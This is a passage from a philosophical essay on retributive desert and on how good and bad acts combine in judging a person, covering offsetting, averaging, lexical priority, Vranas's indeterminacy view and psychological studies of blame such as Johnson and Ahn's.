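where S is its severity and t is how long it lasts. A short, harsh punishment can then equal a long, mild one, and it seems that retributivists shouldn't mind which an offender gets. Tomlin, who is not a committed retributivist, argues that they should prefer the short, harsh one.

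His argument uses three people who commit the same crime. Andrew is punished at once, Barbara is punished fifty years later, and Charlotte dies unpunished after fifty years. How bad each outcome is depends on why it is bad that guilty people go unpunished.

| What is bad | Best to worst | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| An injustice that lasts, whether or not the offender is alive | Andrew, Barbara, Charlotte | Charlotte's case keeps getting worse after her death |
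| A living person going without the punishment they deserve | Andrew first; Barbara and Charlotte equal | Punishing Barbara seems to make no difference |
| An offender never receiving the full punishment | Andrew and Barbara equal; Charlotte last | A fifty-year delay is no worse than none |

Tomlin doubts that the failure to punish Jack the Ripper gets a little worse each day. He suspects that the best view combines the second and third rows, which ranks Andrew's case first, Barbara's second and Charlotte's last.

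All three views favour quick punishment. On the first two, the bad situation continues until the offender has completed the punishment, so a shorter punishment ends it sooner. On the third, delay isn't bad in itself, but an offender is more likely to die before completing a slow punishment. Tomlin rejects the reply that justice only requires the punishment to begin, and gives the example of a court that bans an offender from visiting Birmingham, Alabama, for a thousand years. The ban starts at once, and its total hardship might equal that of a year in jail, but no retributivist would be satisfied with it.

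Retributivists can still reject flogging, for example because it is degrading. They may also care about how a sentence affects an offender's family. Tomlin claims only that desert itself gives retributivists a reason to prefer quick, severe punishments.

His conclusion becomes more uncomfortable if reform reduces what people deserve. A retributivist who wants to deliver the full punishment then has a reason to hurry before the offender improves, or even to stop him from improving. Tomlin finds this unattractive. Retributivists can avoid it by holding that reform doesn't change what people deserve, but then they have to say that the ancient villain still deserves full punishment for everything he did.

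*Punishment and Transformation* (2018) draws nearly the opposite lesson from the fact that people change. It argues that punishment at any time should take account of the relevant evidence available at that time, and that sentences such as life without release are irrational because they ignore later evidence. But evidence that a prisoner has changed is relevant only if change affects what he deserves, or if he is being held to protect other people. Someone who thinks a murderer deserves life in prison for the murder alone can accept the principle about evidence and still keep him there.

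### Remorse after the sentence

In *Retributivism, Penal Censure, and Life Imprisonment without Parole* (2019), Netanel Dagan and Julian Roberts try to show that retributivism can take account of how a prisoner changes. They start from the view that punishment expresses censure, meaning official blame addressed to the offender. When we blame people, we normally pay attention to how they respond. So if a prisoner shows real remorse or tries to repair the harm to the victim, Dagan and Roberts think the state should soften its censure and shorten his sentence. They propose that courts first set the censure at its maximum and later take a "second look", which can lower it but not raise it.

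Ryberg (2021), in *Retributivism and the Dynamic Desert Model*, raises three problems. The first is that cases are hard to compare. Retributivists already find it hard to say whether a reckless crime that did great harm is more serious than a deliberate one that did less. If later conduct counts too, they also have to compare a very remorseful offender with one who feels less remorse but does more for his victim. This is a real difficulty, but anyone who weighs more than one factor faces it.

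The second problem Ryberg raises is that desert would never be final. A prisoner might repent, then let another inmate persuade him that his victim deserved it, and begin to celebrate the crime. If he did this years after his release, the state would have a reason to bring him back. Dagan and Roberts avoid this by allowing only one second look. Ryberg finds this ad hoc, because if remorse matters at the second look, it is unclear why it shouldn't matter at a third. Dagan and Roberts could reply that the state has a limited role in people's moral lives and should stop addressing them at some point. But that would be a reason for the state to stop reviewing the sentence, and what the offender deserves might still change.

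The third problem is how to set the sentence before the court knows whether the offender will repent. Suppose he deserves seven years if he never repents and five if he does. If the court starts with seven and he repents after six, he has served a year too many. If it starts with five and he never repents, he serves two years too few. Retributivists usually think it worse to punish too much than too little, which would favour starting with five, but Dagan and Roberts recommend starting with the maximum.

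Ryberg's example assumes that remorse in the sixth year changes what the offender deserved all along. Dagan and Roberts could deny this and say that remorse reduces only the punishment still to come. On their account, the state was right to blame him while he felt no regret. Ryberg rejects the idea that early remorse might count for more than late remorse, because he doesn't see why the timing alone should matter. But someone who apologises the next day has usually given his victim more than someone who waits six years, so the idea deserves more credit than he gives it.

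The legal philosopher Antony Duff agrees with Dagan and Roberts that censure should respond to the offender, but disagrees that later remorse is a retributive reason to shorten a sentence. Duff (2025) argues in *'Responsive Penal Censure' and its Implications* that remorse would be such a reason only if the judge had set the original sentence assuming that the offender would never repent, which he thinks judges shouldn't assume about anyone. If the judge already addressed the offender as someone who might come to see that he did wrong, his later remorse is the response the sentence called for, and he must still serve the rest of it.

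### Punishing people for their character

Ryberg describes a released prisoner who begins to celebrate his crime but commits no new one. If he deserves more punishment, it is for his attitude. The whole-life theory can allow for this, because it holds that what people deserve depends on their virtue. If virtue means character, a cruel man who has never had the power to hurt anyone deserves as unhappy a life as an equally cruel man who has hurt people.

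Retributivists mostly want to punish people for crimes, which is consistent with the local theory. The cruel man may deserve our dislike if we find out he is cruel, but he doesn't deserve prison, because he hasn't committed a crime. If he does commit one, his character can still matter in a limited way, since a killing done out of cruelty may be more culpable than one done in panic. His other faults, such as meanness with money, would not affect his sentence.

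## Why a large good record seems to license any later harm

Under the additive rule, ten rescues leave Mara at −5 after the killing, and eleven would leave her at +5. The killing and the loss to the man she killed are the same in both cases. But if a total of zero or more puts a person in good standing, the eleventh rescue keeps Mara in good standing despite the killing.

Changing her scores wouldn't help, because the result follows from three general assumptions:

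1. There is some kind of good act that a person can repeat, and it adds at least a fixed amount, *a*, each time.
2. Every harm subtracts a finite amount, *H*.
3. A person whose total is zero or more is in good standing.

After *n* of these acts and one harm, the total is at least *na* − *H*, which is zero or more once *n* reaches *H*/*a*. So for any harm, some number of good acts outweighs it. If returning a lost wallet adds 1, then 105 wallets offset Mara's killing and her fraud, and 10,000 would offset a hundred killings. John and colleagues mention a murderer in the television series *Sherlock* who supports charities, thinks of life as a balance sheet and believes he is "in credit".

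The *Archimedean axiom* is a similar principle about the value of goods. Roughly, as *On Millian Discontinuities* explains it, enough of any valuable thing is better than a single instance of any other. If the same principle holds between good acts and harms, enough good acts can outweigh any single harm, so a large good record seems to license a later one.

An evaluator can avoid this conclusion by denying one of the three assumptions, but infinite scores are a poor way to do that. If a killing subtracted an infinite amount, one killing and fifty killings would give the same total. Even a one-in-a-million risk of killing someone would be infinitely bad, so nobody could drive to work and keep a good record.

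### From a positive total to a permitted killing

The three assumptions concern Mara's standing and don't imply that she was permitted to kill. To conclude that she was, we need a fourth assumption, that an act is permissible whenever the person's total, including that act, stays above some threshold.

Few people accept that a large good record licenses any later harm. Global satisficing consequentialists do, because in Foerster's definition they ask only whether a whole life contains enough good. John and colleagues think any fixed threshold is absurd. They imagine a world where every available outcome is so far above the threshold that Marvin could burn down a house with a family of six inside and the outcome would still be good enough. They conclude that a satisficer should set the threshold relative to what the person could have achieved on that occasion. Marvin's donation then doesn't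 help justify the fire, because the fire makes things worse by the same amount whether or not he gives.

Actualists, who compare what would happen with and without an act, can also permit a harmful act, but not because of a good record. When Mara decides whether to kill, the ten people she rescued are safe either way, so the killing only makes things worse. An actualist can count only the good that the harmful act will bring about. John and colleagues describe a miser who knows that he will never give to charity unless he first does something bad enough to feel guilty about. Actualism may permit the bad act, but only if he couldn't bring himself to give without it. John and colleagues think few people who buy carbon offsets are like this.

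An evaluator can therefore add up Mara's acts, find a positive total and still call the killing wrong. The licence problem remains, however, for judgments of her standing. A woman with a total of +95 who is planning a murder could work out that one more rescue would keep her in good standing afterwards. She wouldn't have permission to kill, but the rescue would spare her one of the consequences.

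Some good acts should still be able to outweigh some bad ones. According to Slate Star Codex, Askell gave a talk with the example of someone who gives her sister a paper cut, then devotes her life to helping the world and saves thousands of people. Nearly everyone finds this acceptable, and Alexander agrees, although he would be less happy if she had only prevented one paper cut elsewhere. A good combination rule should let thousands of rescues outweigh a paper cut but not a murder.

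### Averaging the acts

Averaging divides the total by the number of acts, so a long life doesn't automatically produce a high score. But it doesn't solve the licence problem, because the average is positive whenever the sum is. Mara's eleventh rescue lifts her above zero on this rule too. Requiring a higher average for good standing only raises the number of rescues she needs, to twenty-three if the required average is 5. After a thousand rescues her average would be 9.9, compared with 10 if she had never killed anyone or cheated on her taxes.

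Averaging also fails two of the other demands on a consistent evaluation. Someone who has done two acts worth +10 each has an average of 10. If he then does a smaller kindness worth +2, his average drops to 7.3, so a good act has lowered his standing. The result also depends on how we divide up the record. One act worth +100 and one worth −50 average 25, but if we count the same good as ten acts worth +10 each, the average is only 4.5.

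Dividing the total by the number of years a person has lived would fix both faults, since neither a small kindness nor a new description changes anyone's age, but the licence problem would remain because a positive total divided by forty years is still positive. A person with a good record would also lose standing during a year in a coma.

Vranas (2004), in *The Indeterminacy Paradox*, compares views of this kind to grade point averages, where a student with many C's can still be a good student if the A's far outweigh them. He objects that someone disposed to commit acts as terrible as raping and killing his own mother could then count as a good person, provided he behaved admirably often enough. Vranas uses "averaging" for any view that lets good behaviour fully make up for bad, so his objection also applies to views that add up good and bad acts instead of averaging them.

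### Judging people by their worst act

An evaluator could instead score each person by their worst act. Mara's score would then be −100 however many people she rescued, which removes the licence problem. But after the killing, she could rob a shop every week, or commit a second killing as bad as the first, without lowering her score.

Adding up only the wrongs would make the second killing count. But the foster parent who cheated a customer would get no credit for fostering, and trivial wrongs would accumulate. If a white lie counts as a wrong of 0.1, a man who told 1,051 of them and did nothing else wrong would rank just below Mara.

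To avoid that, we could compare people by their worst acts first and look at the next worst only if those tie. The liar would then rank far above Mara, and her second killing would still count. But a man who committed one killing worth −101 would rank below a man who committed fifty killings worth −100 each, which few people would accept.

Vranas discusses a related view, an *impurity conception*, on which people who behave deplorably in many kinds of situation are bad, whatever else they do. He objects that it condemns people for mildly deplorable behaviour even if they behave extremely well in a much larger range of situations. Averaging has the opposite fault of being too lenient.

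### Credit with a ceiling

The derivation of the licence problem assumes that good acts keep adding at least a fixed amount. If each one adds less than the last, the credit may never reach the size of a grave harm. One formula with this property is

credit = 100*G* / (*G* + 100)

where *G* is the total value of a person's good acts. The credit rises with every good act but never reaches 100. Mara's ten rescues give *G* = 100 and a credit of 50, so her balance after the killing and the fraud is −55. No number of rescues could make up for the killing.

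Knutsson describes the same structure in the theory of value. If the value of two goods levels off as their amounts increase, and the first levels off at a higher value than the second, then some amount of the first is better than any amount of the second.

This rule meets the other demands better than averaging does. Further good acts never lower anyone's standing, and the rankings can't be circular because everyone gets a number. Dividing a rescue into smaller acts makes no difference, as long as the evaluator applies the formula to the total rather than to each act.

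The licence problem remains for harms just below the ceiling. If *G* = 1,000, the credit is 90.9, which covers a harm of 90. If killing a man is worth −100, paralysing him for life might be worth −90. Someone who had made a hundred rescues could do that and stay in good standing. She could do it only once, because the same credit has to cover all her harms together, but surely her record shouldn't allow it even once.

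Nothing in the formula justifies setting the ceiling equal to the harm of a killing, either. If we scored the killing at −99, 990 rescues would offset it. The first rescue also adds 9.1 to someone's credit while the hundred-and-first adds less than 0.1, even though both strangers would have drowned. This difference is hard to accept if the score measures how much good a person has done. It is easier to accept if the score describes character, because after a hundred rescues we learn little more about someone's courage from another one.

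### Wrongs that no good act can outweigh

A more direct solution is to put some wrongs, such as deliberate killing, in a class that no good act can outweigh. An evaluator would first compare people by their wrongs in this class and use the sum of their other acts only to break ties.

The class sets a stricter rule than the ceiling. In *Value Superiority*, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015) call one type of good *strongly superior* to another if any amount of the first is better than any amount of the second, and *weakly superior* if some amount of the first is better than any amount of the second. If we apply this distinction to mixed records, the class gives every deliberate killing strong priority over good acts. The ceiling gives harm only weak priority, because good acts can still outweigh harms that total less than 100.

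The rules give Mara the following results, with her killing and fraud included throughout.

| Rule | 10 rescues | 11 rescues | 1,000 rescues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | −5 | +5 | +9,895 |
| Average | −0.4 | +0.4 | +9.9 |
| Worst act | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| Credit with a ceiling | −55 | −53 | −6 |
| Class of grave wrongs | One killing, then +95 | One killing, then +105 | One killing, then +9,995 |

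Alexander's distinction between making the world worse and breaking a moral rule is a version of the last approach. He puts law above morality and morality above the value of outcomes, and he likes to think of them as separate tiers because nobody really knows how to convert one into another. But he makes an exception for enormous benefits, so the tiers aren't really separate. A large enough benefit can outweigh breaking a rule, though nobody can say how large it must be.

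Anyone who holds that good works can never make up for certain acts, without exception, has to say which acts those are. Suppose the rule covers every deliberate killing. It then doesn't cover a man who beats his neighbour with an iron bar, meaning to leave him barely alive, if the neighbour survives in a coma. It does cover a man who means to kill and succeeds, even if he acted under terrible pressure. Enough good works could therefore make up for the beating but never for the killing, although it is hard to say which man did worse.

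### Five conditions that cannot all hold

John and colleagues turn this difficulty into a proof about whether acts are permissible. The proof covers offsets that prevent harm to people other than the victim, such as Marvin's donation. They argue that five plausible conditions on such offsets cannot all hold.

| Condition | What it says | Who might give it up |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal Offsetting | At least one otherwise impermissible act becomes permissible if a suitable offset follows it | John and colleagues |
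| No Extreme Offsets | For at least some impermissible acts, no possible offset is enough | Global satisficing consequentialists |
| Non-Arbitrariness | If some offset is enough for a given wrong, then some offset, perhaps a larger one, is enough for a wrong that is worse by a negligible amount | Anyone who draws a line between wrongs |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as seriously wrong as B, and B as C, then A is at least as seriously wrong as C | Hardly anyone |
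| Deontic Density | Between any two wrongs that differ by more than a negligible amount, there is another possible wrong | "Clump theorists" and some absolutists |

If Minimal Offsetting is true, someone can offset at least one wrong, and the proof begins with any such wrong. Deontic Density and Transitivity let us line up a series of wrongs from that one to an atrocity, each slightly worse than the one before. Non-Arbitrariness implies that if an offset is enough for one wrong in the series, some offset is enough for the next. Repeating this step shows that some offset is enough for the atrocity. Since the atrocity can be as bad as we like, there is an offset for every wrong, which contradicts No Extreme Offsets.

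Read literally, the density condition is slightly too weak for the proof. Suppose wrongs could have any degree of seriousness below 1 or above 2, but none from 1 to 2. Between any two wrongs of different seriousness there would still be a third, yet no series of tiny steps would cross the gap. John and colleagues explain that they only need to rule out large gaps, and the proof works with that condition.

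Given their result, anyone who believes in offsetting must accept either that people can offset every wrong, including murder and genocide, or that there is an abrupt change somewhere between wrongs that people can offset and wrongs that they can't. Denying that wrongness comes in degrees isn't enough to avoid this dilemma, because the argument requires only some measure of how much worse one act is than another, such as the harm it does or how blameworthy the person is.

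John and colleagues would rather give up Minimal Offsetting, even though this means condemning everyone who relies on offsets to make their flights permissible. They point out that we don't usually accept offsets for small wrongs. If you punch a colleague in the face, a large gift to an anti-bullying charity doesn't make the punch all right. They suspect we are more lenient about carbon because the victims are anonymous, and many are poor or not yet born. They also think we may mistake the judgment that someone who has flown has a duty to pay for an offset for the judgment that, once she has paid, she has done nothing wrong.

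The other responses also face objections. Some philosophers deny that "better than" is transitive for outcomes, but John and colleagues see no similar reason to deny that "at least as seriously wrong as" is transitive. A clump theorist rejects density, holding that wrongs fall into groups with large gaps between them. For example, manslaughter might be far worse if the killer intended serious injury than if he was only reckless. John and colleagues reply that an offender with a weak intention and many mitigating factors may do no worse than one who was extraordinarily reckless and vicious.

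The better reply describes a series of acts that begins with giving someone a paper cut and ends with murdering them. Each act in between may turn out harmless, but has a higher chance of being a murder than the one before. If wrongness rises smoothly with that chance, these acts fill the gap between the clumps. If it doesn't, there must be some probability at which the tiniest extra risk makes an act far worse. An absolutist could accept this, but would then have to explain why small risks of killing aren't all forbidden. Most people would let someone impose a small risk of death for a good enough reason, as when an ambulance driver speeds to a hospital.

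### Whether a sharp line is so bad

The real disagreement is therefore about Non-Arbitrariness. John and colleagues make rejecting it look absurd with an example. Perhaps giving $10,000 to a workplace safety organisation could offset breaking a colleague's arm, while giving millions couldn't offset breaking it very slightly more egregiously.

Part of the absurdity is the jump from $10,000 to no price at all. The ceiling avoids that jump because the good required to offset a harm rises steadily as the harm approaches 100. A harm of 90 requires good acts worth 900, one of 99 requires 9,900, and one of 99.9 requires 99,900. There is still a line at 100, but harms just below it already require more good than anyone could do in a lifetime, so in practice a person who did 99.9 units of harm and a person who did 100 would be in much the same position.

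Non-Arbitrariness also resembles the premises of old puzzles about vague words. Taking one grain from a heap of sand seems to leave a heap, but if that were always true, a single grain would be a heap. We still think there are heaps, and we don't expect to find the exact grain that makes the difference. "Too serious to offset" may be vague in the same way. This reply is stronger when combined with the idea that more serious harms take more good to offset, because vagueness alone doesn't explain why a modest donation should be enough to offset one broken arm and useless for an almost identical one.

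*Millian superiorities* examines whether, in a series of goods whose first item is radically better than its last, some item must be radically better than the next. This is true for weak superiority but false for strong superiority. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Lexical views without abrupt breaks* uses a version of this result to defend views on which some bad things are worse than any amount of other bad things.

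Suppose one killing has a value of −10, one maiming −6 and one theft −4. Further maimings and thefts add less and less, so the total for maimings approaches −12 and the total for thefts approaches −9. One killing is then worse than any number of thefts. But enough maimings are worse than one killing, and enough thefts are worse than one maiming, so there is no single step at which one wrong becomes worse than any number of the next. There is a milder break between maiming and theft, because enough maimings are worse than any number of thefts.

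That helps us compare wrongs with each other. It helps less with offsetting, because we can still ask of each wrong in the series whether any amount of good would offset it, and the answer has to change at some point.

Defenders of carbon offsets have another reason to reject Non-Arbitrariness, which assumes that whether people can offset a wrong depends on how serious it is. Barry and Cullity think it depends on whether the later act restores everyone's safety, and two acts can be almost equally wrong but differ completely in that respect. On this view, the line between Nikita's flight and Marvin's fire isn't arbitrary, even if some flight and some fire were almost equally serious. John and colleagues would answer with Carolina, the mercenary who fires on a crowd and then throws her vest to them. But that is a separate objection to the risk-based view, so the impossibility result alone doesn't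 defeat that view.

### The same problem about people

The proof also works for a person's standing if we replace "makes the act permissible" with "leaves the person in good standing" and start with a wrong that a person can make up for by doing good elsewhere. The series then leads from that wrong to murder.

The first condition is much harder to give up when we judge a person than when we judge an act. John and colleagues can say that the punch was wrong whatever the donation, and few readers will object. But if good done elsewhere could never make up for a wrong in a person's record, the woman who gave her sister a paper cut would be judged no better after saving thousands of lives. Someone who lost her good standing by cheating customers in her twenties could never regain it, even by helping strangers until she was ninety.

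An evaluator who wants a single verdict on each person has two main choices. One is to add up the acts and accept that enough rescues outweigh a killing. The other is to draw a line, preferably a vague one, with the amount of good needed to offset a harm rising steeply as the harm nears the line. The evaluator must then accept that some people with nearly identical records will get different verdicts. The second choice seems better to anyone who thinks some acts are unforgivable. Schools, courts and licensing offices routinely draw lines, and people don't find pass marks or age limits absurd.

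### Giving no total

An evaluator could also answer each question about Mara separately, without combining her acts. It would say that the killing was wrong, that she is highly blameworthy for it, that her rescues show great courage, and that she may deserve both gratitude and prison.

The licence problem can't arise for these verdicts because they don't add her good and bad acts into a total. The eleventh rescue makes the judgment of her courage a little more secure but doesn't change the judgment of the killing.

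Vranas gives the best-known argument that some people have no overall moral status. He imagines a man who rescues people from burning buildings and spends his summers volunteering at a camp for blind children, but who also swindles old people out of their savings and lies in court for money. Vranas calls such a person *indeterminate*: neither good nor bad nor intermediate. He compares such a person to a lake with many very hot areas and many very cold ones, which nobody would say has a mild temperature.

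For example, suppose each student paper gets two scores from −5 to +5, one for reasoning and one for originality. A good paper scores at least +3 on both, and a bad paper scores at most −3 on both. One paper is better than another only if it scores higher on both. A paper with +4 for reasoning and −4 for originality is neither good nor bad. It isn't intermediate either, because an intermediate paper would have to be worse than every good one. This paper isn't worse than a good paper with +3 on both, since its reasoning is better.

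Vranas argues that people can be like this too. If one man is a model husband and father but a tyrannical employer, and another is a model employer but a tyrant at home, neither is better overall. If such people are too different to rank, a short proof shows that people who behave deplorably in many situations and admirably in many others are indeterminate.

Vranas thinks this describes most people. In one of the psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments, 80% of 40 participants gave what seemed to be electric shocks, up to at least 225 volts, to a man who was screaming to be let go. About 80% of all participants later said they had been fairly sure the shocks were real, so Vranas estimates that 64% knowingly did something deplorable. The figure would be 60% even if everyone who doubted the shocks had obeyed. In another experiment, a thief took a stranger's radio on a beach. All ten people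 who had agreed to watch her belongings chased and stopped the thief, compared with 4 of the 36 she had only asked for a light. From studies like these, Vranas calculates that at least about 71% of people would behave deplorably in many situations and admirably in many others.

That figure depends on a few staged situations, mostly from the 1960s and 1970s, and on calling it admirable to run after a radio thief. But his more cautious claim doesn't require an exact figure. In *Against Moral Character Evaluations*, Vranas (2009) argues that what we know about particular people rarely shows whether they are mixed in this way, so if most people are mixed, we are almost never justified in calling anyone good, bad or intermediate. He would replace these verdicts with judgments about how someone behaves in a limited range of situations.

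Vranas's theory doesn't solve the licence problem for Mara, however. It lets admirable behaviour make up for deplorable behaviour in a few situations, though not in many. If Mara would kill only in the one situation where she did, his principles allow an evaluator to call her a good person. An evaluator who wants to avoid that result has to judge the killing separately from her general behaviour.

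The theory is also too lenient at the other extreme. Vranas imagines a dictator called Schitler who orchestrates the murder of millions but behaves admirably in a great many other situations, such as risking his life to save strangers. On Vranas's view, Schitler isn't a bad person. Vranas admits this is counterintuitive, but says Schitler could be much more bad than good without being bad, just as it would be inaccurate to call someone who is a genius in some respects an idiot. He also considers the view that extremely deplorable behaviour in many situations always makes a person bad, however admirable the rest of their behaviour. That gives the right answer about Schitler, but it again requires a line between the extremely deplorable and the merely deplorable.

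### People nobody can rank

Separate verdicts still allow some comparisons. If two people have committed equivalent killings and one has also carried out more rescues, she ranks above the other. If two people have carried out equivalent rescues and only one has killed, the killer ranks lower. But Mara has done both more good and more harm than a neighbour who never rescued or harmed anyone, so neither ranks above the other.

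Being unable to rank two people is different from judging them equal. If Mara and her neighbour were exactly equal, returning one lost wallet would put Mara ahead. But Mara has ten rescues and a killing on her record, and her neighbour has neither. Someone who can't rank them now still won't be able to after she returns a wallet, even though returning it makes her better than she was.

Incomplete rankings like this aren't circular, but they can still lead to bad choices. Suppose a committee replaces its candidate whenever the next one isn't worse. It begins with a version of Mara who returned the wallet, replaces her with the neighbour, and then replaces him with a version of Mara who didn't return it. Each replacement looks acceptable, but the committee ends up with someone worse than its first candidate. It could avoid this by never choosing anyone who ranks below a person it has already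 turned down.

The committee would still need some way to choose between Mara and her neighbour. If it is recruiting for a lifeboat crew, it could give courage more weight. If it is looking for someone to run a women's refuge, it could rule out anyone who has killed. But if it has to give a prize to the better person, it may have to admit that neither is better.

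## How people weigh mixed records, and whether good deeds loosen their own conduct

A prize committee comparing Mara with a neighbour who never rescued or harmed anyone might decide that neither is better. Psychologists usually don't offer people that option. They describe someone's good and bad acts, ask for an overall rating, and try to work out how people arrived at it. In a second line of research, they study how people treat their own records, and whether doing something good makes them more willing to do something bad.

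### Adding, averaging and the worse of two acts

Early researchers wanted to know whether people add or average what they learn about a person. The two rules give different results when we learn something mildly good about a person already known for better things, because the new fact raises the total but lowers the average.

The psychologist Norman Anderson ran a test of this kind in 1965, using personality traits instead of acts. People read short lists of traits and rated how likeable a person with those traits would be. Adding mildly favourable traits to very favourable ones didn't make the person more likeable, which suggested that people were averaging. *Averaging processes in ratings and choices based on numerical information* (1974) describes a similar test in which participants saw samples of grocery stores' prices and rated how much they would like to shop at each store. Neutral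 prices made their ratings less extreme, but would have made no difference if participants had been adding. If people judge each other in the same way, they sometimes think less of someone for a small kindness, which is one of the faults of averaging as a rule. But they may judge serious wrongdoing, such as murder, differently from how they rate grocery stores.

In *Morality Judgments*, Birnbaum (1972) asked people to rate the overall morality of pairs of objectionable acts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one pair contains two acts rated −5 each and another contains acts rated −2 and −8. Both pairs sum to −10 and average −5, so anyone who adds the ratings, or averages them with fixed weights, should rate the pairs the same. Birnbaum found that people's ratings of a pair also depended on how far apart the two acts' individual ratings were. A model that included this difference accounted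 for more than half of the variation that the additive models had left unexplained.

Giving the worse act extra weight can produce such a result. If it gets 70% of the weight, the pair with −2 and −8 comes out at −6.2, while the pair with two acts at −5 stays at −5. The worst item in a set may have extra influence outside moral judgment too. In Birnbaum's *Multiattribute judgment* (2021), people said how willing they would be to take a new COVID-19 vaccine, given its price, risks and effectiveness. He again rejected adding and averaging with fixed weights, in favour of a model that treats the lowest-valued attribute differently from the rest.

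Good deeds do not easily make up for a very bad one. *Principles of moral accounting* (Johnson and Ahn, 2021) cites experiments that Birnbaum published in 1973 and, with Riskey, in 1974. In these experiments, someone who had done something extremely bad needed many good deeds to restore their reputation, if they could restore it at all. The paper also cites research on trust, in which it took a long run of trustworthy acts to repair the damage from one untrustworthy act. When that act also involved deception, trust sometimes never came back.

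People also differ in how they combine information. In *Individual Differences in Information Integration During Moral Judgment*, Forsyth (1985) asked participants to judge someone who had kept or broken a common moral norm, with mildly or extremely good or bad results. The judgments of participants who scored high on idealism fitted an averaging rule with unequal weights. When the result was extremely bad, keeping the norm did little to improve their judgment of the person.

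Repairing the harm seems to count for much more than other good acts. Hommers and Anderson told people stories about two stamp collectors, one of whom had ruined some of the other's stamps. Participants imagined being the victim and decided how much to punish the offender, who in some versions gave the victim some of his own stamps. This repayment affected the punishment more than the damage did, especially among younger participants, some of whom were only four. The effects of intent and damage roughly added together, but the effect of repayment didn't simply add to either. Because participants imagined being the victim, they also imagined receiving the stamps, which may have made them more lenient.

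### Riley's plastic

Johnson and Ahn ran nine studies with American participants recruited online. The first four used ten short stories in which someone does harm and may also do about as much good. In one, Riley uses five pounds of plastic products in a week, and it costs $9 to clean up that much plastic waste. In some versions, Riley also gives $9 to an ocean cleanup project. Participants rated how much blame or praise Riley deserved overall, on a scale from −5 to 5.

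The table gives the difference in blame between pairs of versions, averaged over the ten stories and measured in standard deviations. By convention, psychologists call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. The last three figures are the midpoints of Johnson and Ahn's confidence intervals.

| What changes | In Riley's story | Difference in blame |
|---|---|---|
| Whether there is an offset | Gives nothing, or gives $9 | 1.07 |
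| Size of the offset | Gives $9, or gives $18 | 0.25 |
| Order | Gives the money before using the plastic, or after | 0.60 |
| Direct match | Pays to clean up oil spills, or plastic | 0.19 |
| Similar or unrelated good | Volunteers on election day, or pays to clean up oil spills | 0.11 |

In each row, participants assigned more blame in the first version. The last difference was too small for Johnson and Ahn to rule out chance, and the effect of doubling the donation was not reliable across stories.

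Johnson and Ahn call the first result *partial offsetting*. Giving $9 greatly reduced the blame, but participants still thought people like Riley deserved a little blame. An evaluator who adds up good and bad acts can get this result by giving a harm more weight than a benefit of the same size. But the second $9 should then remove as much blame as the first, and it removed far less. Participants gave no praise on balance even to people who had done twice as much good as harm.

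A rule that caps credit would produce this *diminishing sensitivity*. The cap would have to be very low to fit these stories, because participants already gave less weight to additional good once the good deed was as large as the harm. Johnson and Ahn cite a similar finding about charity. People thought someone who gave a suggested donation of $10 was much warmer than someone who gave nothing, but giving $20 made no further difference.

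Participants blamed people more when the good act came first, although the acts were the same, and neither a sum nor a ceiling can explain that. But the stories differed in more than order. When the donation came first, Riley used the plastic "since this plastic consumption was offset by last week's donation". Somebody who reasons like that seems to feel entitled to do harm, and participants may have objected to the reasoning more than to the order. Johnson and Ahn acknowledge that they can't tell whether people give more weight to the latest act or respond to the motive for it. Mara's reason for killing wasn't that her rescues entitled her to, so it is hard to say from Riley's case whether people would think better of Mara if the rescues had come afterwards.

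Other research on the order of acts has found effects in both directions. Psychologists have long found that first impressions are powerful, but Johnson and Ahn also describe an *end-of-life bias*, in which people give far more weight to what someone did near the end of life than to what they did earlier. Perhaps people think later acts reveal the true self. Anyone with this bias will think better of a killer who reforms than of a benefactor who kills at seventy, even if both do the same amount of good.

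The last two rows of the table are relevant to the case of Hiroki, who drops a brick on Gemma's foot and then gives to charity. Participants thought better of a good act that directly counteracted the harm, such as picking up litter in the neighbourhood where the person had dropped it. They didn't clearly prefer picking up litter in another city to mowing a neighbour's lawn. Johnson and Ahn had checked beforehand that another group rated these two sorts of good act as equally beneficial. John and colleagues expected many people to feel that a gift to a charity for bricklayers' feet is better than one to UNICEF, but any such preference seems to be weak.

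### Why people blame Taylor for a flight

Johnson and Ahn think people work out what kind of person would do both acts, and then blame that person accordingly. This is close to the view that acts are evidence of character. It can explain why a good act only partly offsets a bad one, because somebody capable of discriminating against a loan applicant is still capable of it after helping another one. It can also explain why doubling a donation hardly matters, since we learn something about Riley from the first $9 and not much more from the second $9.

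To test this, Johnson and Ahn asked participants to rate character as well as blame. Character ratings followed the same pattern as blame. They improved greatly after the good act, but only a little more if it was twice as large, and they were lower when the good act came first. Participants also rated strangers fairly highly, giving someone about 1.6 on the scale from −5 to 5 when they knew only that the person bought coffee on the way to work. After a harm and an equal offset, the rating was near zero, so participants still thought less of the person than of a stranger.

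The fifth study examined why some of the ten stories attracted more blame than others. The balance of harm over benefit and the person's apparent character both helped predict these differences, but participants' belief that the act broke a moral rule did not. Johnson and Ahn's model explained 98% of the variation in blame for the harmful acts alone, but it used three predictors to fit only ten stories, and a model can easily overfit so few cases.

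Johnson and Ahn's sixth study is better evidence. In it, 400 people judged a traveller and a company that had each paid to offset their carbon emissions. Participants' views of the offsetter's character predicted blame about seven times as strongly as their views on whether the emissions broke a moral rule. Together, these two judgments explained about half of the variation in blame, while participants' general moral theories explained almost none. People who agreed that it can be right to harm an innocent person for the greater good were no more forgiving of the traveller than people who thought that certain rules always hold.

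These results don't show that judgments of character cause blame, because people who dislike the traveller for flying may give low marks on every question. So in the last three studies, Johnson and Ahn kept the acts the same and changed what participants knew about the person. In one study, Taylor flies across the United States and then pays for enough trees to absorb the carbon. Some participants read that Taylor also volunteers at a homeless shelter, and others that Taylor cheats on a partner and lies to friends. The second group blamed Taylor more for the same acts, by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

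Remorse had a smaller effect on blame. Participants blamed Taylor slightly less for a flight that Taylor felt guilty or ashamed about, and thought Taylor less likely to repeat it. It made no difference whether Taylor worried about being a bad person or about being seen as one. This is a little surprising, because concern for one's reputation seems a worse motive.

In the remaining study, Johnson and Ahn described the conduct either as something a named person did or as the sort of thing travellers do. Participants blamed the named person more, but only when the conduct included an offset. Johnson and Ahn suggest that the motive for an offset is often unclear, which gives people more room to read something into the details. The finding also means that ordinary judgments of mixed conduct can change with the description, though judgments of plain harm did not in this study.

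### What survey answers can settle

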